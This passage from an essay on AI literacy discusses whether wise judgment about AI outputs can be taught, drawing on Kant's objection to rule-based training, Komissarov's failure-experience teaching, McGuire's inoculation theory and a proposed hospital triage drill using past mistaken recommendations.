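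Real experiments are further from settling the question. Their participants priced apartments, solved logic problems or did schoolwork, and none had to decide whether to release or withdraw an AI system. Researchers also cannot find adults who know nothing about AI, so they can only compare people who know more with people who know less.

Averages matter more for Article 4, because a government that wants wiser decisions has to choose what to fund and can reasonably prefer whatever works best for most people. So far, both practice in questioning AI and tools that make people think look more promising than lessons on how models work, but researchers have not compared them directly. The evidence on those lessons is too thin to conclude that they are useless.

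### Can anyone teach wisdom about AI?

The idea of teaching people to make wise decisions faces an older objection. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom comes from long experience, and Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules cannot replace it. Someone must judge whether a rule covers the case at hand. If that judgment required a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on. At some point a person has to see what the case requires without relying on a rule. Kant remarks that a doctor may know many excellent rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them.

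This is a good objection to training that consists of rules. A hospital can tell its nurses to check the triage system's advice "when something seems unusual", but the rule doesn't help a nurse who can't tell which patients are unusual. It is a weaker objection to training in general. Kant himself thought that examples and practice sharpen judgment, and hospitals already teach young doctors by having them treat real patients under supervision.

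Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies this to AI. Komissarov teaches students to decide whether to accept an AI system's output, verify it or pass the question to a human expert. Students are often impressed at first and accept too much. They become frustrated when the AI fails, for instance by inventing a citation, and by the end they trust it for some tasks and not for others. Komissarov argues that instruction cannot replace experiencing these failures, because a student who has only heard that AI invents things is easier to fool than one who has already been fooled.

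The argument borrows from research on persuasion. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people resist an argument better after meeting a weak version of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease, and later studies supported this. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea on AI, and the evidence from the courses is a teacher's informal observations. In one of the theory's most impressive results, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation to around 5.4 million people on YouTube, and viewers got better at recognizing it. This result fits the argument imperfectly, because the videos were short lessons with examples and nobody had fooled the viewers first.

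Komissarov's courses do include simple lessons on how AI works, such as what a model can remember within a conversation and why the text it produces is plausible but not necessarily true. Komissarov thinks these lessons may stop people from treating AI as an authority or a friend, but calls the idea speculative. Tully and colleagues' findings make it a little more credible, because a person who knows why a chatbot sounds wise may feel less awe. If so, a rough idea of how AI works would be useful mainly because it changes the user's attitude, and it would not enable anyone to predict the system's next mistake.

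Experience with AI can also mislead people. Suppose the triage system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and a nurse sees 40 patients a shift. The nurse will encounter about one such mistake every five shifts, but may never learn of it if the patient moves to another ward. Meanwhile, the nurse will notice hundreds of good recommendations. People who rely on AI also may not develop the judgment needed to spot its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but those students then did 17% worse in exams than students who had not used it.

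A hospital can give nurses better experience than ordinary work does. In one afternoon, it could show them fifty old cases, including ten mistaken recommendations, and tell them immediately afterward which mistakes they had missed. Each nurse would see more mistakes than in two months of working five shifts a week. The exercise could also make nurses too suspicious of a system that is nearly always right, so the trainer should tell them the real error rate.

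Such a drill can help a nurse spot mistakes, but it cannot make a careless nurse care about them or determine how much risk a director should accept for shorter waits. The hospital would also have to collect new mistakes for the drill after every model update.
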